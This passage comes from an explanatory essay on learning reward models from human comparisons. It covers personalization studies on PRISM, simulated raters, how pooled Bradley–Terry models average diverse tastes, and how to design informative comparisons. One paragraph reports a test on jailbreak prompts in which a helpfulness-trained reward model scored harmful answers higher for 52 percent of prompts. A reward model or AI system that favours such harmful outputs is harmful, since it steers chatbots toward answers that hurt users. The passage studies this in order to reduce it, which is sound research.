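| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on PRISM, with or without personalization, produced most of the improvement. In first choices, the personalized model led the pooled one by 0.113 in log-odds, so under a logit model it would win about 53 percent of direct comparisons. This lead narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and rankings made after the full conversations showed no clear difference. The gap in ratings, 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, was significant. Participants also said they would pay ten cents a week more for the personalized model, but this difference was borderline too.

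The written descriptions may have done badly partly because they made the chatbot's answers shorter. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the penalty disappeared from participants' choices and rankings. The personalized model kept a significant advantage over the original, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Personalized training may therefore have picked up preferences about more than length.

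Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small because people share many preferences and because the pooled model is already partly personalized. People with different tastes ask about different things, so a model can learn from the prompt what kind of answer its author is likely to want. The two-year gap probably doesn't explain the small gain, since 92 percent of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

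Raters' inconsistency also limits what personalization can achieve. Participants rated and ranked the four chatbots after each conversation, but they ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 68.8 percent of the time.

### Real raters and simulated ones

Researchers usually test personalization on simulated users, because real ones with long histories are hard to find. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographics, values and stated preferences. When GPT-4o ranked the chatbots from a participant's real conversations, its overall results closely matched the human ones, except that it put the pooled model above the personalized one. It identified the participant's favorite 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it also held the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3 percent, and the simulated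 users' messages were much more alike than real people's.

Simulated raters can still show whether an algorithm works. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses a version of the EM algorithm that assigns each rater to exactly one group and trains a separate reward model for each group. GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, half with one set of preferences and half with another, and the method sorted all of them correctly within four rounds. This shows that the method can recover two groups that the researchers created, but not that real raters form groups.

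The same caution applies to the EM-based extensions of DPO. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the EM procedure has no guarantees. The procedure returns as many rater types as the developer specifies, so its output is not evidence that raters fall into distinct types.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, do not use rater identities. They take 550,000 pairs of responses, subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, and find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a separate reward model, and a few examples from a new user determine the weights. The "users" in their tests were benchmark categories, such as humor and scientific rigor. With five examples per category, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 71.4 percent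 for a single reward model to 90.0 percent. Random directions reached 84.8 percent, so most of the gain came from adapting the weights rather than from the choice of directions. The method could find a direction for humor even if all raters liked jokes equally, because it looks for differences between responses rather than between raters.

Reward factorization is closer to conjoint analysis. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write rater i's reward as

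r_i(x, y) = λ_i1·φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ·φ_J(x, y),

where a neural network learns the J base rewards φ from everyone's choices, and the λs are personal weights, much like part-worths on attributes that nobody has named. Once the base rewards are fixed, finding a new rater's weights is an ordinary logistic regression. The method chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about those weights, so 15 answers gave as much accuracy as more than 40 answers to random questions.

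The method needs several raters to judge the same pair to learn the base rewards, which is rare in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models simulate the participants and supply 50 judgments per prompt. With fewer than ten answers from a new simulated user, the method's AUC was 10 to 15 percent higher than a pooled reward model's. Chen and colleagues' results for real PRISM raters suggest that the simulation overstates such gains, perhaps because a language model told to prefer concise answers does so more consistently than a person would.

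Shenfeld and colleagues also tested personalization with 28 human volunteers, using 15 comparisons to learn each volunteer's weights. In another 15 comparisons per volunteer, the volunteers preferred personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77). But they never saw answers optimized for average tastes, so some of the 67 percent may reflect improvements that all of them would have liked.

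Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared personalized and pooled reward models on real people's choices. Their model uses a rater's past choices to describe what the rater probably wants from the current request, then turns the description into a weighted rubric. They sorted these descriptions into 50 clusters so the model can also score a response as similar raters might and average the results. The table shows accuracy on PRISM raters whom earlier researchers selected as especially suitable for personalization. All the reward models are built on Llama 3.1 8B.

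| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three earlier personalized models | 56.7–58.3% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 32 scorings for the rater | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings for the rater and 8 for similar raters | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 scorings for similar raters only | 57.7% |

The pooled model beat all three earlier personalized models. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by two points, but it also reasons in writing before it scores, so the gain may not come from personal information. Adding similar raters' scores to the average helped only a little, giving about the same accuracy as using more scorings for the rater alone. Similar raters' scores alone did worse than the pooled model. Either raters in the same cluster still differ a good deal, or the clusters don't capture the differences that matter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues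 settled on 50 clusters because more clusters added computation without improving accuracy, so the number doesn't mean there are 50 kinds of rater.

### Small differences or short histories?

Personal information may add so little because raters mostly want the same things, at least on the attributes these datasets measure. Or raters may differ a great deal, but in ways that take more than six conversations to detect. Chen and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much each explanation contributes.

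If scores and features follow bell curves, a model that explains a share R² of the variance in score differences ranks a share

1/2 + arcsin(R)/π

of pairs correctly. An accuracy of 65.8 percent then corresponds to an R² of about 0.23. Knowing every rater's exact weight on length would add 0.17², or 0.029, to R² and raise accuracy by about 1.1 points. Knowing the exact weights on refusals, coherence, numbers and names, and lists as well would bring the total gain to about 2.5 points.

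With six conversations per rater, the estimates capture only about 8 percent of the variance in the weight on length, and the expected gain from that weight is about 0.1 points, close to what Chen and colleagues observed. Personalizing from short histories therefore seems to miss most of the possible gain, which is itself only two or three points on these features. The results from PRISM-X and Community Alignment are consistent with this, as personalization helped slightly in both.

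The calculation covers only what PRISM measured. If none of the responses contains a table, for example, the data can't show whether some raters love tables and others hate them. Raters may also differ more on longer answers, or in tasks such as coding and creative writing. An average gain can also be small because only a few people get most of it. If 18 percent of raters prefer paragraphs, a chatbot that always writes lists suits most people but gets the format wrong for the same minority every time.

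### What would a latent class analysis add?

Movva et al. and Chen et al. both assumed that weights follow a bell curve, and they estimated how much each weight varies separately from the others. So their results don't show whether the raters who prefer paragraphs form a distinct group, or whether they share other tastes, such as a dislike of practical tips. A latent class model of all the features together could answer both questions. An analyst would compare its predictions for held-out raters with those of a mixed logit. Letting each class have its own scale would help separate inconsistent raters from those with different tastes.

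If most raters fell into two or three groups, a developer could train a chatbot for each group and work out which group a new user belongs to from a few of that user's choices. If tastes vary smoothly, a setting that users can adjust by degrees would make more sense.

Community Alignment is the best public dataset for this. According to Kirk and colleagues, it contains 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries. It also identifies the raters, some of whom made more than 200 comparisons. PRISM identifies its raters too, but each rater's history is short. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 68,371 scored responses in 8,011 conversations. PRISM-X adds over 67,000 judgments from 530 of the same people, so researchers can check whether someone assigned to a class in 2023 still belonged to it in 2025.

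Kirk and colleagues list HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena among the datasets that lack stable rater identities or detailed information about raters. But at least some Arena votes can be grouped by user, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested their model on Arena users' histories.

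## What does a single pooled reward model average?

Personalization has gained little so far, and most developers still fit one pooled model to everyone's choices. The model's scores estimate raters' utilities if all raters share the same tastes. When tastes differ, the scores generally don't estimate average utility, and the model can score a response higher even though its average utility is lower.

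### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70 percent of raters value a response at +1 compared with its rival, and the other 30 percent value it at −10. Everyone chooses according to the logit model. The majority pick the response 73 percent of the time and the minority almost never do, so its overall share is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) = 0.512.

A pooled model fits this share with a reward of log(0.512/0.488), or about +0.05. The average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

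More raters wouldn't change the result. A minority that valued the response at −1,000 wouldn't change it either, because raters can't reject a response more than 100 percent of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias analyze a general version of this example in *The Sign Estimator* (2025). If the majority's utility is +1, the pooled reward is positive whenever the majority exceeds about 68 percent, however strongly the others object.

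The distortion comes from the logistic curve, which is nearly straight for small gaps in utility and flat for large ones. On the straight part, averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging utilities. The weights on paragraphs in Community Alignment, which have a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, are mostly small enough to fall there. If they follow a bell curve, pooling shrinks the average weight by only about 4 percent when two responses differ by one standard deviation of the feature. The distortion is larger when some raters have strong preferences.

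*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students. A minority need that information to work out how to afford college. Training on the pooled choices teaches the chatbot to leave out the information about Pell Grants.

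### Average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, a term from voting that here means a response's average chance of beating the other responses when a random rater compares them.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, every response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b),

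where both sums run over the other responses b. The model's predicted win rates for a therefore have the same total as the observed ones. Raising r(a) raises the left side, so responses with higher average win rates get higher scores. The theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common in the data and that each response can have any score. A neural network that has to generalize from few comparisons follows it only approximately.

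If each rater chooses without noise, the Borda count averages percentiles instead of utilities. A response that a rater ranks last gets the same percentile whether it is slightly or far worse than the next one. The pooled ranking still generally matches the ranking by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The two rankings can differ when some responses are more divisive than others.

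*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally large groups who read summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary wins 50.3 percent of comparisons with each of the other two, so the pooled model ranks it first even though its average utility is the lowest.

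A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with, and how often. Suppose two equally large groups assign utilities of 6 and 3 to one response, 1 and 9 to a second, and 4 and 4 to a third. The second has the highest average utility. The pooled model also ranks it highest if the third makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses, but at 4 percent the model ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited data.

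The same paper finds this sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. Average utility favored the fourth answer, "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

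Pooling can cause problems even if raters agree, because they may have followed different instructions. In half of the HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52 percent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4 percent, and the combined model for 25 percent.

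To address this, they had the model predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's instructions, affects the choice. When they ranked responses by the bottom 1 percent of this range instead of its average, one version's jailbreak rate fell from 32 to 13 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 percent, two points below the ordinary combined model's.

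### The red bus and the blue bus

Choice modelers have long known that a logit model can predict badly when an option is added. In their standard example, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. One would expect half of the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses, but a logit model fitted to the earlier choices predicts that a third will choose each option.

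The prediction follows from a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In a logit, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(V(i) − V(j)), which doesn't depend on any other option. The car and the red bus were equally popular before the blue bus was added, so the logit must still give them equal probabilities, and it must give the blue bus the same probability as the red one.

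A mixed population violates IIA even if each person obeys it. Suppose half of the commuters give the car a utility of 3, the other half give it −3, and everyone gives both buses 0. With only the red bus available, half of all trips are by car. Adding the blue bus makes the car's share 91 percent in the first group and 2 percent in the second, or 47 percent overall, while each bus gets 27 percent. Each individual's odds of choosing the car over the red bus stay the same, but the population's odds rise from 1 to about 1.75 because most of the blue bus's riders already took the bus.

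*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can mislead reward models. Suppose 60 percent of raters like one kind of answer and 40 percent like another. Each rater sees two answers of the first kind and one of the second, and picks a favorite. The majority split their votes, so the three answers get 30, 30 and 40 percent. An ordinary logit gives the minority's kind a higher reward, by log(40/30), or 0.29. If raters saw one answer of each kind, the majority's kind would get the higher reward, by log(60/40), or 0.41. A language model that already tends to write what most people like makes the problem worse, because it supplies more of the answers that split the vote.

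Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. One trained on sets of one concise and three informative answers did so less than half of the time. The raters were simulated and the published results come from a single prompt, but the arithmetic behind the result doesn't depend on either.

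Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might help. In the example with three answers, pairing the winner with each loser wouldn't be enough, because the minority's answer would still win 40 of every 70 pairs against each of the others. Full rankings would work, since 60 percent of raters would rank both of the majority's answers above the minority's. Choices among three or more responses can reveal groups that pairs conceal, but only if the model fitted to them allows for groups.

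Pairwise data avoid vote splitting, but the resulting ranking still depends on which responses are compared. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) considers near-copies, which are responses that differ only by a synonym or a small change in grammar. Adding many near-copies of one response changes the average opponent that the other responses face, which can change their ranking. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, weighting the comparisons to account for near-copies solves this problem, provided that similar responses have similar win rates.

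Social choice theorists use the name IIA for a related condition, that a third option should not affect how a group ranks two others. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained with RLHF chose the majority's favorite of two options. When the training data included a third option, the model almost always chose the other of the original two. A voting rule called maximal lotteries, which selects a mix of options that no other option beats on average, chose the original favorite with and without the third option.

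### Undecided raters get more weight

Aouad and colleagues describe the pooled model in terms of part-worths. If the attribute differences between paired responses follow a bell curve centered on zero, the pooled part-worths are proportional to

E[w(b)·b], with w(b) = E[σ′(b · d)].

Here b is a rater's part-worths, d is the attribute difference between two responses, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, which equals σ(1 − σ). The outer average runs over raters and the inner one over pairs. The slope is also the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 when a rater is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 when the rater picks one 99 percent of the time, so the pooled model gives undecided raters more weight.

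If the responses in the running example instead differ on one attribute by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 1, raters with a part-worth of 1 get a weight of 0.207, and those with a part-worth of −10 get 0.0392. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.0392 × 10, or about +0.03, so the pooled model still has the wrong sign.

In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, w(b) falls about as fast as b grows for very decided raters, so the influence of these raters seems to level off instead of vanishing. Here, a rater can never have more than about 1.9 times the influence of one with a part-worth of 1. Aouad and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the raters who care most end up ignored.

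With several attributes, the weights can distort trade-offs even when no group is extreme. Suppose half of the raters have part-worths of 2 for detail and −1 for lists, and the other half have 0 and 1. The average part-worth for lists is zero. But the second group gets a weight of 0.207, compared with 0.141 for the first, because it is less decided. The pooled model therefore assigns lists a part-worth 23 percent as large as the one for detail.

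### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' remedy keeps the pooled data and changes the loss. Their sign estimator fits utilities to predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how confident each prediction is.

It relies on tastes being symmetric around the average. For every rater who likes a response more than average by some amount, another must like it less by the same amount. If two responses have the same average utility, these deviations cancel and each wins half the time. If one has a higher average, it always wins more than half the time, so a model that predicts majorities correctly also ranks responses correctly by average utility.

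A mixed logit with normally distributed part-worths satisfies this assumption. The population in the running example doesn't, because its minority is much further from the average than its majority. In that example, the response wins 51 percent of the time, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the pooled logit.

The method also needs more data than an ordinary regression. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. Finding the best fit exactly is computationally hard, and Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

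They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a utility function with 2,880 weights to each persona and used the average of these functions as the true target. Both methods learned from choices generated from the fitted functions.

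| | Pooled logit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average weights | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Same, with the variance of personas' tastes multiplied by 12 | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An angle of 63 degrees is large, since unrelated weights would be about 90 degrees apart. The pooled model still ranked 88 percent of the pairs correctly, presumably because many of the 2,880 weights hardly affect these comparisons.

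The researchers also tried latent class estimation, using the EM algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF*. Two classes improved on the pooled logit, but three or five did worse than two. They suggest that each class had too few raters or that the algorithm stopped at a poor solution. Each simulated rater made only five choices, so the algorithm had little data. The sign estimator, which doesn't use rater identities, did better than all of these.

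Its advantage held even though the personas' tastes weren't symmetric. But the personas may not differ from one another as real people do. Hung and colleagues found that language models standing in for survey respondents reproduced differences between subgroups poorly, and this experiment tests averaging over such differences.

### Can any method recover the average?

The average utility in the running example is −2.3, but the choices would look the same if every rater valued the response at +0.05. With one anonymous choice per rater, no method can tell these two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, when choices are noiseless, any rule that turns anonymous comparisons into a ranking gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population.

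A good fit doesn't rule this out, because a Bradley–Terry model fits both populations perfectly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that developers can guarantee a perfect fit, for instance by always taking the winner from a "good" generator and the loser from a "bad" one. The score then reflects how much more likely the good generator was than the bad one to write a response, whether or not people agree about that response.

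How much average utility can a method lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by what the method achieves. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and let s be the log-odds of choosing correctly when two utilities differ by 1. With one comparison per person, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least

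(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

For s = 5 this is about 2.5, so in some population the method gets only 40 percent of the possible average utility. Standard RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least about twice this bound when s is large, and limiting drift from the starting model can make the ratio grow exponentially with s. Nash learning from human feedback, which applies maximal lotteries under such a limit, stays near the lower bound. The theorems cover only worst cases and don't measure how close real raters come to them.

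Repeated choices by the same person make the average recoverable. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each rater judges the same pair d times, afresh each time. If a response wins W of these, their simplest good estimate of its utility gap, in log-odds, is

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

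Three wins out of four give an estimate of 0.83, and four out of four give 2.08, where the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. Averaging these estimates over raters works because their expected value is the first d terms of an infinite series for the true log-odds, and the rest of the series shrinks quickly as d grows. The number of repeats needed therefore rises only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

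In the running example, the estimated average is positive with up to three repeats and turns slightly negative with four. It stays far from −2.3 because someone who rejects all four times could have a utility of −10 or −5. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming known bounds on utilities.

### A similar dispute in political science

Political scientists have argued over what their conjoint experiments average. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object that researchers take the average marginal component effect (AMCE) to show what most people prefer, although it can indicate the opposite.

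Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of raters comparing AI responses always choose the correct answer, and prefer the one without a list only when two answers are equally correct. The other 40 percent always choose the answer with a list and use correctness to break ties. If both attributes are randomized, adding a list lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points in the first group and raises it by 50 points in the second. The AMCE of a list is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50, or +5 points, even though most raters prefer answers without lists, other things equal.

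Bansak and colleagues replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which they argue matters more in elections than which attribute a majority prefers. The AMCE measures this effect however much voters differ and however strong their preferences are. Real candidates almost never differ in only one attribute, so a majority's preference with everything else equal rarely decides a contest. Both sides seem right about the mathematics, but they disagree about which quantity researchers should estimate. Bansak and colleagues also propose ways to estimate other quantities, such as the effect on the probability of winning.

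*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains that an AMCE compares profiles' average chances of being chosen. When respondents choose between two profiles, that average chance is the profile's Borda count, with competitors weighted by how often they appear. The AMCE of a list is therefore the average Borda count of profiles with a list minus that of the same profiles without one.

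A reward model preserves the order of the Borda counts but not the distances between them. The average effect of a list on the model's scores can therefore differ from the AMCE, and could in principle even have the opposite sign.

Abramson and colleagues object that the AMCE can depart from what the majority wants, as it does in the example because the minority cares more about lists. Aouad and colleagues make the opposite objection to the pooled reward, that it gives strong preferences too little weight. A Borda count does reflect how strong a preference is, but only through how often that preference decides a choice.

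### Should strength of preference count?

The case for average utility often rests on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if society treats people alike. Aouad and colleagues rely on this result but note that it concerns preferences over gambles, while reward models score definite responses.

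*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an argument based more directly on the data. Choices don't determine the zero point of anyone's utility, so a rule for combining utilities shouldn't depend on it. Adding 5 to all of one rater's utilities doesn't change how responses rank by average utility across raters. But it can change which rater is worst off, and therefore which response a rule that maximizes the worst-off rater's utility would choose. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities give rankings that don't depend on the zero points.

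Neither argument shows that utilities estimated from choices are comparable between people. The logit measures each rater's utility relative to the noise in that rater's choices. A rater whose logit utility for a response is −10 may find it intolerable, or may care little but follow a simple rule, such as never choosing an answer with emojis. The choices are the same in both cases. An average of logit utilities gives more weight to consistent raters, whether or not they have more at stake.

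There are also reasons to limit each rater's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they point out that raters can gain by misreporting under a Borda count. Averaging utilities could reward exaggeration more, because a rater who mildly disliked a response could reject it every time and be counted as someone who strongly disliked it. In a pooled model, a rater who would otherwise choose the response 27 percent of the time can only reduce that rate to zero.

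The Pell Grant example is persuasive because we know from outside the data what is at stake for each group. Developers could gather similar evidence, for instance by asking raters how much a response matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on reported utilities recovers the average utility even when raters differ. Comparing raters then depends on whether one rater's 80 out of 100 means the same as another's.

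## How should comparisons be designed?

Raters' choices can reveal a taste for some quality only if the responses they compare differ in that quality. Conjoint researchers plan those differences before they collect answers, but developers of reward models usually don't. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice as sampling several responses to each prompt and sending raters two of them chosen at random.

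### The information in one comparison

Let x be the first response's row of attributes minus the second's. Let y be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p = σ(b · x) be the logit probability that the rater picks the first. The log-likelihood of this one choice is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The logistic function has a slope of p(1 − p), so the log-likelihood changes with the part-worths b at the rate (y − p)x. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ, whichever response the rater picked. Here xxᵀ is a table with the product of the i-th and j-th attribute differences in row i and column j. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the more precisely it determines the part-worths, so statisticians call

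p(1 − p)xxᵀ

the information in the comparison. Information from independent comparisons adds up, and inverting the total gives the approximate variances of the estimates. In the earlier example, 100 pairs differed only in length and the concise version won 62 percent of the time. The total is 100 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 23.6, and the standard error is 1/√23.6, or 0.21.

If two responses have the same length, the entry for length in x is zero, and so is every entry of xxᵀ that involves length. The choice between them therefore provides no information about how much raters value length, no matter how many raters make it.

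The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a lopsided pair in which one response wins 90 percent of the time. An analyst therefore needs almost three of these lopsided comparisons to learn as much as from one even comparison with the same attribute differences. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

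### Balance, overlap and D-efficiency

A conjoint design is balanced if each level of an attribute appears equally often. It is orthogonal if the attributes vary independently so that, for example, long answers are no more likely than short ones to contain a list. Designers also try to avoid overlap, where profiles in the same question share a level of an attribute, because the question then provides less information about that attribute, or none if there are only two profiles.

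Suppose a researcher can ask a fixed number of questions about correctness, conciseness and list format. Changing one attribute at a time leaves a third of the questions for each. If every pair instead differs on all three attributes, each question gives information about all three part-worths. There are four kinds of pair, and using them equally often keeps the attributes uncorrelated. If the pairs in both designs are about equally closely matched, the second design gives three times as much information about each attribute.

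D-efficiency expresses this kind of comparison as a single number:

D-efficiency = [det M / det M₀]^(1/K)

M is the design's total information, M₀ is the information from an ideal orthogonal design with the same number of questions, and K is the number of part-worths. A larger determinant (det) means a smaller region of uncertainty around the estimates. The one-at-a-time design has a third of the ideal information on each attribute, so its determinant is 1/27 of the ideal design's and its D-efficiency is 1/3.

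Software can search for a good design by trial and error. The program that Brauner (2026) describes in *From Prompts to Preferences* tries every level in every position, keeps any change that raises the determinant, and repeats the search from several random designs. In a demonstration study with four attributes of three levels each, the design reached a D-efficiency of 0.61, so it needed roughly 1.6 times as many choices as the ideal design. A high D-efficiency for main effects doesn't rule out aliasing with interactions.

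Such calculations often set all part-worths to zero, which assumes that raters are equally likely to choose either answer in every pair. This assumption can be a poor guide when one attribute matters much more than the others. For the invented raters, with part-worths of 1.6 for correctness, 0.5 for conciseness and −0.3 for a list, a correct answer beats a wrong one that differs from it in both style attributes 69 to 92 percent of the time, so style seldom decides the choice. If both answers are equally correct, raters choose the one with the better style only 55 or 69 percent of the time, and each comparison provides about 1.8 times as much information about conciseness. A researcher who mainly wants to learn about style should therefore compare answers that are equally correct.

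### Why even pairs are hard to judge

When two responses are evenly matched because they are nearly identical, x is close to zero and the comparison provides almost no information. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT's interface, where two responses were so close in content that it was hard to say which was better. Evenly matched pairs are informative when they involve a trade-off, such as a rambling but correct answer against a concise one with a small error. To judge such a pair, a rater has to notice all the differences and weigh them against each other. Some raters will get tired. Others will look at one or two attributes and ignore the rest, which Brauner mentions as a known problem with conjoint questions.

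The formula assumes that raters are equally consistent on every pair. If a hard trade-off doubles the noise in a rater's judgment, each utility gap is half as large relative to the noise, and the information falls to a quarter. An even pair then provides 0.0625 units of information instead of 0.25, less than the 0.09 from an easy pair with a 90 percent favorite.

Designers also need to know the part-worths to construct an even pair. If raters have opposite tastes, a pair that is even on average may be lopsided for every individual. Aiming for moderate gaps seems sensible, since a pair that one response wins 70 percent of the time still has a p(1 − p) factor of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an even pair.

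### Preferences that a dataset cannot measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. The measurable preferences concern features that differ between the paired responses, so researchers can study them before anyone labels the pairs.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the responses vary in different ways. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models that differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. On abortion, for example, one model might give substantive information while another declines to discuss it. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model and are fairly consistent in style, but they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM is therefore better suited to studying how people feel about refusals,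 and Community Alignment to studying what content people prefer in advice.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* why they collected Community Alignment this way. They studied two dimensions on which people's values vary widely around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses selected to cover these dimensions, and preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned secular and toward self-expression. Only 41 percent of people had scores within the models' range.

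Raters can only choose from the responses they are shown. Among sets of four ordinary responses from one model, on average only 15 percent included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent included one that expressed survival values. More random sampling did not reliably help. Asking a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values raised the figures to 60 and 53 percent.

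To test whether this matters for training, they had GPT-4o choose among responses to PRISM's prompts as if it were a rater who always favored one of the four values. Language models fine-tuned on choices among ordinary responses, including PRISM's original ones, hardly learned the value, and GPT-4o preferred their answers to the untrained model's only about half of the time. When the models were fine-tuned on choices among the jointly written responses, GPT-4o preferred their answers about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because GPT-4o both labeled the data and scored the results, the exact figures depend on how it interpreted each value. But it judged both kinds of response in the same way, so the failure must have come from the ordinary responses.

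Asking a model for variety has drawbacks. Raters in Community Alignment disliked irrelevant mentions of sustainability, which may be a side effect of telling a model to express diverse values. Developers also prefer to compare responses that the model in training would plausibly write, and on this evidence it seldom writes traditional answers.

### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Generating extra responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge them, so several methods produce a large pool and send only the most informative pairs to raters. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), D-optimal design, which chooses pairs to maximize the determinant of the information matrix, is particularly popular.

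Scheid and colleagues choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a language model's internal activations, and that both the features and the weights are bounded. Because no one knows yet which pairs will be evenly matched, they choose pairs using only the differences in features. They prove that this method's worst-case error is close to the smallest any method could achieve. One consequence is that comparing the two best responses can waste a label if their features are similar.

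Shen and colleagues chose pairs in rounds, so they could use the current reward model to estimate p. They treated the inputs to the model's last layer as the attributes and applied the full formula, p(1 − p)xxᵀ. In each round they drew 500 prompts, picked 125 to 1,000 pairs for labeling and retrained the model. They compared eight selection rules on responses from three language models to prompts from two datasets. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked new responses best and gave the most stable results, ahead of those trained on the most even pairs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better.

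Comparing responses to different prompts also improved efficiency in most cases, and in principle it would help with the arbitrary zero point of each prompt. But existing reward models did the labeling in these experiments, and they can score a recipe and a legal answer on one scale more easily than a person can compare the two. Using models as labelers also leaves out the main drawback of even pairs, which is that people get tired of making hard trade-offs.

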